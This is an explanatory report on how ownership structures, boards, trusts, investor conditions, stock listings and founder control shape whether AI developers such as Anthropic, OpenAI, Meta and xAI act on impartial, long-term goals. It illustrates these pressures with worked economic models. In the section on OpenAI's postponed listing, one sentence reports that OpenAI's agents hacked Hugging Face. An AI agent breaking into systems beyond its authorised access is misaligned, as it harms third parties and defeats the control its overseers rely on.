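# How ownership, governance, incentives and state control shape AI developers' commitment to impartial, long-term goals

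## What it means for an AI developer to hold impartial, long-term goals

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems say they work for the good of all humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each made this their official purpose, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a similar aim. These companies also need money, staff, customers and a government that lets them operate, and the people who provide these things have their own aims. Whether a company keeps to its stated goal when doing so hurts its business depends partly on who owns it, who can dismiss its chief executive, how it pays its staff, what its rivals are doing and what governments demand of it.

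An impartial goal counts everyone's interests equally, regardless of nationality or ties to the organisation. A long-term goal gives real weight to effects decades or more ahead, including those on people not yet born. An organisation can have one kind of goal without the other. A charity that treats malaria wherever it finds it is impartial, but may plan only as far as the next rainy season. If a family runs a firm for the benefit of its great-grandchildren, the firm's goal is long-term but not impartial, because it puts the interests of a few people first.

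A developer is committed to a stated goal if it is ready to act on it even when that means losing money, position or speed. Neither a mission statement alone nor good conduct that would have been profitable anyway counts as commitment.

### Four aims that resemble impartial ones

Product safety covers harm from the product itself, mostly to its users, so a developer may build safe products and still serve only its owners. Suppose a company releases a model that passes every test, and two rivals respond by cutting their own testing from six months to six weeks. The release makes the company's owners richer and harms none of its customers, but the rivals' shorter testing adds risk for everyone else. Only a company with an impartial goal has a reason to consider that risk.

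Obeying the law is also different from holding impartial, long-term goals, and the two can conflict. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways competing developers could cooperate on safety, including an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. But agreements between rivals to restrict output are suspect under US competition law, while a developer that races ahead alone does not run that legal risk. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a case may deter such agreements, even when they would benefit the public.

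National interest is harder to separate from impartial goals, because a company can sincerely believe that its own country's success is good for everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) quotes the founders' letter that opens the prospectus for Anthropic's IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. The founders promise to work with "free societies" against authoritarian abuse, and say that Anthropic already helps the US government and its allies with tasks that include intelligence collection. An intelligence agency gathers information about foreigners for the benefit of its own citizens. The founders' goal is impartial only if they help because they think a world led by democracies is better for people everywhere, including those foreigners, and would not help otherwise. An impartial company and a partial one would act differently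 only when the home government wants something that is bad for outsiders. Anthropic's usage policy bars mass surveillance abroad as well as at home, which is some evidence that its goal is impartial, and the company says that keeping to its limits has cost it revenue.

General corporate responsibility means that a board considers customers, employees, neighbours and the environment as well as shareholders. A developer might build a data centre outside a small town, pay for a new school, keep local electricity cheap and treat its staff generously. The people who benefit all have some connection with the company. Someone on another continent whom a criminal attacks using the company's model has no such connection, and neither do people who will be born in 2090.

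### What the developers say they are for

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It repeated the mission in a policy agenda in June (OpenAI, 2026). The mission is plainly impartial, but it does not mention the long term. It also no longer mentions safety, because OpenAI removed that language during its restructuring, Gioino (2026) reports. OpenAI's Charter, a longer statement of principles, still has a section on long-term safety.

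Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found the same purpose in the company's certificates of incorporation, where it replaced an earlier version without "long term". The company's front page, *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier*, has the shorter phrase "humanity's long-term well-being". Of the five developers compared here, only Anthropic includes both humanity as a whole and the long term in the purpose itself.

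Felstead quotes Google DeepMind as saying that it is working to ensure that "AI benefits everyone". This claim is also impartial, but it specifies no time horizon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that his company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. That promise concerns who gets the product and leaves open whose interests count when the product does harm.

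xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so the mission that governs it is SpaceX's. Fortune (2026) quotes it from the company's stock-market filing: to "make life multiplanetary", to understand the universe and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". No other developer looks so far ahead, but there is no claim in it to count everyone equally. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* reports a worry of the finance professor Jay Ritter, who thinks that profits from the Starlink satellite business may go on sending people to Mars and never reach shareholders. If he is right, Musk is ready to pay for a long-term goal, which is commitment of a kind. Whether a settlement on Mars is what most of humanity would choose to buy with the money is another question.

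A developer gives up nothing by publishing any of these sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus, alongside a warning that the company "cannot assure" investors of achieving it. Lawyers put such warnings in every prospectus, so this one is weak evidence in either direction. A pledge is more informative if keeping it would require the company to give something up. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would lose its position in the industry if it kept that promise. But OpenAI would judge which rivals qualify,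 and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also keeps the freedom to revise its operating principles, and promises to be open about when and why it does so.

### Shareholders, directors and votes

A company raises money by selling shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on part of the company's future profits. Shareholders elect the directors who form the board, and the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders influence decisions such as whether to release a product by choosing directors or selling their shares, and do not normally vote on those decisions directly.

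Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those, or for the purpose, they serve. In a typical American company the duty runs to the shareholders, who can enforce it with votes and lawsuits, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to the charity's purposes, and usually only the directors themselves and the state's attorney general can go to court over a breach. (OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form between the two.)

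OpenAI says in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but this duty is legally weaker than it sounds because no member of the public can sue on humanity's behalf. The closest enforceable duty is limited to decisions about safety and security. In those decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring require its directors to consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.

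An owner's share of the votes can differ from its share of a company's economic value. At SpaceX, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Class B shares are therefore super-voting shares, which carry far more votes than their economic value would give them. In its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), SpaceX reported that Musk held 12.2% of Class A shares and 93.3% of Class B shares, which gave him 84.3% of the votes and the power to choose the board. This makes him a controlling owner, a person or body with enough votes to decide who sits on the board, whatever its share of the profits. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is also a controlling owner. It owned 26% of OpenAI's for-profit company when the restructuring closed in 2025, but under the rules in OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director and can replace them at any time.

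Anthropic's founders share power with a separate trust. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but the trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

### Why an organisation may not do what its members want

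A company full of well-meaning people may still behave badly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises the explanation given by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A bidder offers to buy a company at a high price, planning to raise profits by dropping its social aims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shareholder would gain $500 by accepting but would give up $10,000 to keep the company as it is. If her decision has a one in 100,000 chance of settling the outcome, refusing is worth only ten cents to her, so she sells. Thousands of others who feel as she does also sell. Directors who want to keep their seats expect this, so they drop the social aims before any bidder appears.

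The argument fits companies with many small shareholders, but it fits poorly where one owner or trust holds the votes, as at most of the AI developers described above. A gap between wishes and conduct can still arise at these companies for other reasons. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

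The same thing can happen between companies. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting, so they might keep racing even if every one of them sincerely prefers a slower race.

### The delay inequality

A little arithmetic helps to keep these pressures apart. The inequality below is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers, and not a result from the literature. A company has a profitable model ready, and someone with the power to decide is thinking of holding it back for the sake of people outside. The decision-maker delays if

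λkB > sC + R

On the left, B is the delay's benefit to others, and λ is how much the decision-maker values a dollar of that benefit relative to a dollar of his or her own. The fraction k is the part of the benefit that remains after rivals react, which is small if a competitor releases a similar model the following week. On the right, C is what the delay costs the company, and s is the share of that cost the decision-maker bears. R is the decision-maker's expected personal loss from removal. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing a job and shares together worth $1 billion makes R $100 million.

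Suppose B is $10 billion, C is $2 billion, R is $0.1 billion, λ = 0.1, k = 0.5 and s = 0.1. The left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.3, both in billions of dollars. The left side is larger, so the decision-maker holds the model back. If rivals react faster and k falls to 0.2, the left side drops to 0.2 and the company releases the model, although nobody's values have changed.

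The threshold is k = 0.3. At k = 0.25, the company would release without the delay, even though delaying would do others $2.5 billion of good and cost the company $2 billion.

| Factor | Terms | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and the need for capital | C, R | Delay costs more when the company must soon raise money; investors with votes can threaten the leader's job |
| Controlling owner | λ, s, R | The owner's values count directly; a secure owner has R near zero, but a large stake raises s |
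| Legal purpose | λ, R | Directors may, or must, count outsiders' interests, with less fear of shareholders' lawsuits |
| Boards and trusts above the company | λ, s, R | They choose leaders and can protect or dismiss them; trustees without shares have s = 0 |
| Pay in shares | s | Executives feel more of the company's loss |
| Staff and suppliers | C, R | They can leave, withhold computing power or force a leader out |
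| Rivals | k, C | They undo the benefit of a delay and take the customers |
| Governments | k, C, R | A rule that binds every developer raises k; lost contracts raise C; threats and appointments change R |

Some factors can both encourage and discourage delay. If the decision-maker has complete job security, so that R = 0, but also receives 40% of the company's profits, the right side becomes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and they release the model even at k = 0.5. Control favors delay more when it doesn't come with a large financial stake.

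The left side also explains why outsiders find it hard to judge a company's motives, since it depends only on the product of λ and k. A leader who cares a good deal (λ = 0.1) but expects rivals to undo most of the benefit (k = 0.2) behaves the same as a leader who hardly cares (λ = 0.02) and has no rivals (k = 1). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, which either kind of leader could have written.

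The inequality is crude. It assumes that one person decides once, with known numbers, and it leaves out other shareholders' losses, which an impartial decision-maker would also count.

### Character or structure?

A sceptic could say that most of this is beside the point because what matters is the sort of people in charge. This objection has considerable merit. If λ is zero, no arrangement of votes and trusts makes the left side positive. If λ is 1, the left side in the first example is 5 against 0.3, and only a very bad structure would change the outcome. The law also leaves plenty of room for directors' character to matter, since American courts generally do not second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. The Los Angeles Times commentary makes a similar point about people who buy Anthropic's shares, who will have to trust seven founders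 to do the right thing for humanity.

But somebody chose those seven. Musk's character matters so much at SpaceX because its charter lets him choose the board. A company's structure also determines whose character will matter next. The founders' special share at Anthropic starts to lapse if the group that holds it includes fewer than three of them for 90 days in a row, and they lose their 50.1% of the votes after a 450-day transition.

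Structure also limits what leaders can do. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman said they were acting for the mission. One can believe them and still doubt that the dismissal helped the mission, because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. By their own account, those directors had the character that the sceptic asks for, yet most of them had left the board within days. This is only one case, and people still disagree about whether the board's judgement was sound.

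## Investors, the need for capital and stock-market listing

AI developers pay to build a new model well before customers pay to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports, from the accounts in Anthropic's prospectus, that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went on serving customers, and most of the rest paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Google can cover costs like these from its advertising business, but a company that sells only AI has to raise the money from others.

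*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that banks seldom lend to start-ups, so most of the early money comes from investors who want a share of later profits. Venture capitalists expect one or two big successes to pay for all their failures, so they have reason to favour risky strategies. OpenAI tried less demanding sources of funding, first donations and then stakes with capped profits (up to 100 times the sum invested), but eventually argued that neither would cover the cost of AGI.

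Investors also attach conditions. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic may cover some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, to the chip company Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune, gives the standard interest rate as 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the notes can convert at 85% of the market price and the rate rises to 13%, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full $42 billion.

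Anthropic has also committed much of its future spending. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary, it has signed roughly $500 billion of computing deals that it cannot cancel and must pay for whether or not it uses the chips. Many of its customers, however, can stop buying at any time, and the five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue.

Anthropic keeps those customers by releasing new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the company delayed its next model by six months, it would still have bills to pay, while nearly everything it sells became old by its customers' standards. In the delay inequality, buying ahead therefore raises C, the company's cost of delay, even if no investor complains.

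### Amoral drift, step by step

In amoral drift, the threat of a takeover leads directors to drop a company's social aims, even when most shareholders want to keep them. Hart and Zingales (2017) derived it from a small economic model in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*.

In the model, a company can act in a "clean" way, or in a "dirty" way that earns more and harms outsiders. Each shareholder gives the harm a weight λ between 0 and 1, much like the λ in the delay inequality. She applies the weight only to decisions for which she feels responsible, so she will hold shares in a dirty company quite happily if she had no part in making it dirty. When shareholders vote on the policy, she votes for clean if

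λd > π(dirty) − π(clean)

where d is the harm and π is the profit.

In this invented example of a takeover, a clean company's shares are worth $100 each. If the company were run dirtily, its shares would be worth $112 each, but it would do $30 of harm per share. Every shareholder gives harm half the weight of profit (λ = ½), so each counts the harm as $15, which is more than the $12 of extra profit. They would all vote to keep the company clean.

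A bidder who cares only about money now offers $110 a share. As a group, the shareholders would refuse, because they would gain $10 and cause harm that matters to them as much as losing $15. But the bidder makes his offer to each shareholder separately. He promises to buy every share offered to him and announces that if he wins a majority, he will force out the remaining holders at $105. Each shareholder then compares selling with keeping her shares.

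| What she expects | If she sells | If she keeps her share |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | $110, and she can buy another share for $100 | A share worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds | $110 | $105 |

Selling is better in both rows. She still cares about the harm, but if her choice has a one in 100,000 chance of settling the outcome, her $15 of concern counts for only a small fraction of a cent in her decision. She sells, and so does everyone else. The bidder makes $2 per share, while outsiders suffer $30 of harm per share.

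The same people would have voted against the plan because of how the costs differ. A vote costs the voter nothing unless it decides the result, so she may as well vote as if it will. Keeping a share, by contrast, costs her $10 or $5 whatever the others do.

Nobody has a similar incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up. The buyer would have to pay at least $112 for a share that would be worth $100 once the company was clean, and everyone who would welcome the change would prefer someone else to pay for it. Hart and Zingales assume that the buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from the good deed, and they accept that others may question this. Their model therefore excludes a billionaire who would enjoy owning the reformed company.

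### When nobody can buy control

Hart and Zingales doubt that a bid like this would work in the United States today. Court decisions in Delaware, where many American companies register, have made it hard to force out the last holders at much less than the offer price. If those holders received $110 in the example instead of $105, a holder who expected the bid to succeed would gain nothing by selling. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that in effect requires the bidder to win a vote first.

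The belief that directors have a duty to maximise shareholder value survives, though Hart and Zingales consider it mistaken. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, he says, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

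At several leading AI developers, a bidder could buy every share on the market and still not gain control. Anthropic's founders, for example, would keep their 50.1% of the votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. This would stop a hostile buyer from replacing all the directors at once.

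Founder control can protect a company from takeovers, but it may not be enough to make the company keep its promises. Hart and Zingales name Google and Facebook as prominent examples of founders retaining control, and neither company's record is encouraging. Google included the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, charged it with deceiving users about their privacy, and a second privacy case ended in a $22.5 million penalty. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing.

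Outside shareholders sometimes press a company to consider the harm it does to others. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at Meta's annual meetings, and the company had pushed back. Hart and Zingales (2022) describe a dramatic increase in such pressure, some of it for actions that may lower a company's market value. Taking votes away from public shareholders reduces the influence of these activists as well as that of investors who care only about profit.

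Google and Meta suggest that the need for profit can influence even a company that nobody can buy. A founder with a majority of the votes can keep his position when the share price falls, but the company still has to sell more shares or borrow if it needs cash. We cannot use these two cases to estimate how often founder control fails, because they are famous partly for what went wrong.

### Anthropic's listing

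Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. These figures come from The Tech Portal, several of them from the amended prospectus of 2 November.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised in the public offering | $81.3 billion |
| Raised including a private sale to chip and cloud companies | $107.3 billion |
| Company's value at the offer price, on shares outstanding | About $1.1 trillion |
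| The same, counting shares still to be issued | About $1.5 trillion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567 million |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion |
| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion |

At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in revenue over a year, slightly less than the bills due over the next year, which exclude salaries. The total commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the total a little higher in a filing of 10 November, at $900.9 billion, with much of the spending running through 2045.

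These ratios would be alarming at a company with steady sales, but Anthropic's sales in its latest quarter were about twelve times those of the same quarter a year earlier. The contracts depend on rapid growth continuing, and growth from one quarter to the next has already fallen from 145% to under 50%. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five computing deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, those five deals alone would exceed it by $35 billion a year.

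In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales observe that a founder who wanted managers to pursue profit could have the company take on a lot of debt. The contracts Anthropic's founders have signed work in much the same way, although the founders say they have a different aim.

In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of the public's shares. It also said that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that lack similar limits. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it competes for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. The company gave investors no figure for its safety spending,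 but it had said earlier that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research during a sample week in July.

A shareholder who bought after these warnings has little reason to complain if Anthropic later gives up revenue for safety. That makes restraint easier to defend, though not necessarily more likely. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more critical in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability might advance faster than safety.

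Demand for the shares was strong anyway. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic sold them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that they rose more than 34% on the first day, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. In Hart and Zingales's model, investors who expect a company to act clean will pay only what a clean company is worth. The strong demand may therefore mean that buyers believe safety helps to sell Claude, or that they doubt Anthropic will ever give up much for its mission. They are certainly counting on a great deal of growth, since the valuation is roughly 30 times annual revenue.

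After the debut, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He also said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." This goes further than the prospectus, at least as thezvi reads it, because Amodei did not make the promise depend on what the rest of the industry does. But he named no test result or date that would trigger a delay, so Anthropic alone will judge what is necessary.

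The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model, on 9 November, the day before it set its price range. Keeping Amodei's promise would have been expensive in such a week, though the timing does not prove that the company rushed the release.

### OpenAI's conditional funding and its postponed listing

OpenAI's investors made some of their funding conditional on a change in the company's legal form. Investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, announced that the total could drop to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

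Trading in existing shares later valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the March round. But Weber and Renbarger (2025) noted in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that much of this value still depended on the conversion, and they called the unfinished process a real threat to the company. OpenAI completed the conversion before the deadline.

SoftBank had no power to order OpenAI's directors to restructure the company, but it did not need that power because, under its terms, refusing could cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. A director who cared only about the mission could have accepted in good faith, reasoning that OpenAI could do little for humanity if it ran out of money and fell behind. That argument is hard to fault in any one case, but it would also justify accepting almost any condition an investor set.

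By September 2026 OpenAI could put off raising money through a stock-market listing. In June it had filed confidentially for a listing, but Sam Altman told Fortune that it would not happen in 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI felt no pressure to list and had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate.

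Others suggest commercial reasons. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait and see how the market receives Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware notes that the delay comes amid widespread concern about an AI bubble. These explanations could all be true. Safety was also a commercial problem by then, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and it would have had to explain the hack to prospective shareholders.

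OpenAI's postponement of its share sale is weak evidence of commitment, because the company kept selling its products. On 10 September, the day before the interview, it unveiled a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms, built on its new GPT-6 Astra model. Staying private also spared it the disclosures required of listed companies. Gadinis thinks such disclosures could be as powerful a check on Anthropic as anything in its corporate structure, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. The public learned the size of Anthropic's purchase commitments, for example, from its prospectus.

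### Does listing shorten a company's horizon?

Altman assumes that a listing would interfere with long-term work. Economists have tested a related claim, that listed companies neglect good investments to protect quarterly earnings.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. Private companies seldom publish their accounts, so the economists used a database of figures that accounting firms had supplied about their clients. They assumed that a company with a few close owners is under less pressure to please the market in the short run. The private companies invested about 7% of their total assets a year, and the listed ones about 4%. Listed companies also raised their investment less when their opportunities improved, especially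 in industries where share prices respond most to news about earnings. This difference between industries is the most persuasive result, because short-term pressure would produce it and other differences between listed and private companies probably would not.

Other evidence points the other way. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard, in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016), studied nearly 75,000 US natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less to new opportunities than listed ones did. When a project needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell it to listed companies. Naomi Feldman and colleagues, in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), used corporate tax returns, which represent American companies better than a commercial database does. They found that listed companies invested more overall, particularly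 in research and development.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compares companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew. It uses swings in the stock market after filing to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies. Those that listed lost inventors, and their own later patents received fewer citations, but they bought more technology from outside.

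The gas industry is probably the closest match to frontier AI, since both need huge sums before they earn anything. Still, none of these economists measured whether a company would give up profit to benefit outsiders. They treat higher investment as a sign of far-sightedness, and by that standard Anthropic, with spending commitments through 2045, is very far-sighted. But the worry about AI developers is that they will invest so much in growth that they cannot afford to stop.

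### Capital that buys time

Amodei also argued for listing, saying the offering had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and so "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

This is partly true. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected to receive about $79 billion from the offering and had arranged another $26 billion from the private sale, for a total of roughly $237 billion. Suppose that holding back a model for six months cost the company half its revenue for that period, or about $17 billion at the latest rate. Anthropic could absorb that loss, but a rival with $5 billion in the bank and a funding round to close by spring could not, even if it had good intentions.

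The terms of funding matter as well as the amount. Shareholders cannot demand their money back when growth slows, whereas Broadcom's notes become more expensive then. Anthropic says that raising money through a listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding. It was not desperate for cash, since at the end of June, as thezvi points out, it still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

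But most of the new money is already committed. The $107.3 billion that Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised equals about 12% of the company's purchase commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five computing deals cost $103 billion a year. At that rate, $237 billion would last little more than two years without revenue. If Anthropic signs new contracts as quickly as it raises capital, it will need to raise more after each round.

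It could wait longer if it were able to postpone its contracts or pass the equipment on to someone else. Passing on the chips it is leasing through Broadcom may be difficult. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that these processors, which Broadcom produces for Google, are riskier to lease out again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

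## Founders, parent companies and foundations as controlling owners

A company can sell shares to the public and still keep the buyers out of its decisions if one owner holds most of the votes. Hart and Zingales suggest a similar approach to founders who fear amoral drift. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a founder can write social aims into the company's charter, keep shares with extra votes, or set up an entrenched board like a charity's. All of these shift power from ordinary shareholders to the board or a controlling owner.

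When nobody can buy a company or dismiss its leader, much of investors' influence passes to the owner, so the company is about as impartial as whoever controls it. An owner who cares nothing for outsiders will run the company much as a hostile bidder would have.

### How a small stake can outvote everyone else

Suppose a company has 100 shares, each with an equal claim on its profits. The founder holds ten Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 votes and the public has 90, so he can elect every director even though he bears only 10% of any loss.

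More generally, a holder who owns a fraction e of the shares, each with m votes, outvotes all the one-vote shareholders combined when

me > 1 − e, which means e > 1/(m + 1)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, he needs just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%, to hold a majority of the votes. Super-voting shares usually become ordinary shares when their holder sells them. If the founder in the example sold one of his ten shares, he would have 90 votes against 91 and lose his majority.

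Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to the example. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that he controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and hardly any Class A shares. This gives him about 13.5% of all shares and 60.8% of the votes. If holding back a model reduced Meta's value by $10 billion, his shares would lose about $1.35 billion and other shareholders' would lose the rest. Because he bears only that fraction of the loss, restraint is fairly cheap for him, as is any other project he likes.

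According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk held 42% of the equity in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and about twice that share of the votes shortly before the company went public. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and other investment officials objected that outside shareholders would carry most of the risk without a matching say. SpaceX kept the arrangement, and investingLive (2026) reports that it also planned to claim "controlled company" status, which exempts a company from some stock-exchange rules, such as the requirement for a majority of independent directors.

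The listing hardly weakened Musk's control. According to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026), an amended prospectus in June showed that he would keep more than 82% of the votes after the sale. SpaceX could therefore raise tens of billions of dollars while reducing his share of the votes by only a few percentage points.

### What Zuckerberg and Musk have done with their votes

In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Zuckerberg to limit Meta's spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. At most companies, such a letter and a large fall in the share price would have put the chief executive's job at risk, but Zuckerberg kept spending. In 2025 Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, accounted for about $21 billion, or 18%, of the company's costs.

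Meta's directors defend the share structure by saying it lets them focus on the long term, and Reality Labs is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders, because the project is a bet on what Meta's future customers will buy. At the 2026 annual meeting, Zuckerberg described four opportunities in AI, which were better apps and advertising, personal agents, business agents and AI hardware (Barchart, 2026). All four are things for Meta to sell.

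Shareholders at that meeting also voted on a proposal about the two classes of shares. It received 26.5% support, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's tally. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, as his board recommended, a rough estimate from the attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed is that more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favour.

Meta would not necessarily be more impartial without Zuckerberg. A shareholder proposal for a report on human rights received 4.2% of the votes, and one on oversight of AI data received 10.2%. Assuming Zuckerberg voted against both, about one in eight of the other votes supported the first and about a third supported the second, so both would have failed even without his votes. Most of Meta's outside investors seem to want more power over the company, but apparently not for the benefit of people outside it.

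Musk merged SpaceX with xAI in an all-share deal. He controlled both companies, and no group of other shareholders had enough votes to stop him. The deal gave xAI access to income from Starlink, a profitable satellite business. Most AI start-ups have no such source of funding. Starlink brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, while the AI division lost $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

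People who had invested in rockets now also owned part of an AI company that spent heavily. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) reports capital spending of $7.7 billion on AI in that first quarter, about seven times the $1.1 billion spent on the space division. SpaceX earns back some of its AI spending by renting out equipment. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month.

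SpaceX still rewards Musk for pursuing his older ambition of settling Mars. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026) describes an award of up to a billion shares for meeting goals that include a settlement of at least a million people there. Few boards that answered to ordinary investors would pay their chief executive for that. But the votes that let Musk pursue Mars also let him put most of the money into AI instead, and they would let him drop either aim. Control protects a founder's goal from other people, but not if the founder changes his mind. Sharing control among several founders offers some protection against that. At Anthropic, The Straits Times reports, a majority of the seven founders must agree on how to cast the votes of their special share.

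### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

DeepMind's founders gave up control early, when they sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014. Google then covered DeepMind's large losses, so its researchers could work for years on problems with no obvious product. This support served the public well at least in the case of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind made AlphaFold's predictions freely available, and two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

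DeepMind's founders still wanted more legal independence and negotiated with Google for years to get it. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use among the options. According to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, the founders believed that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

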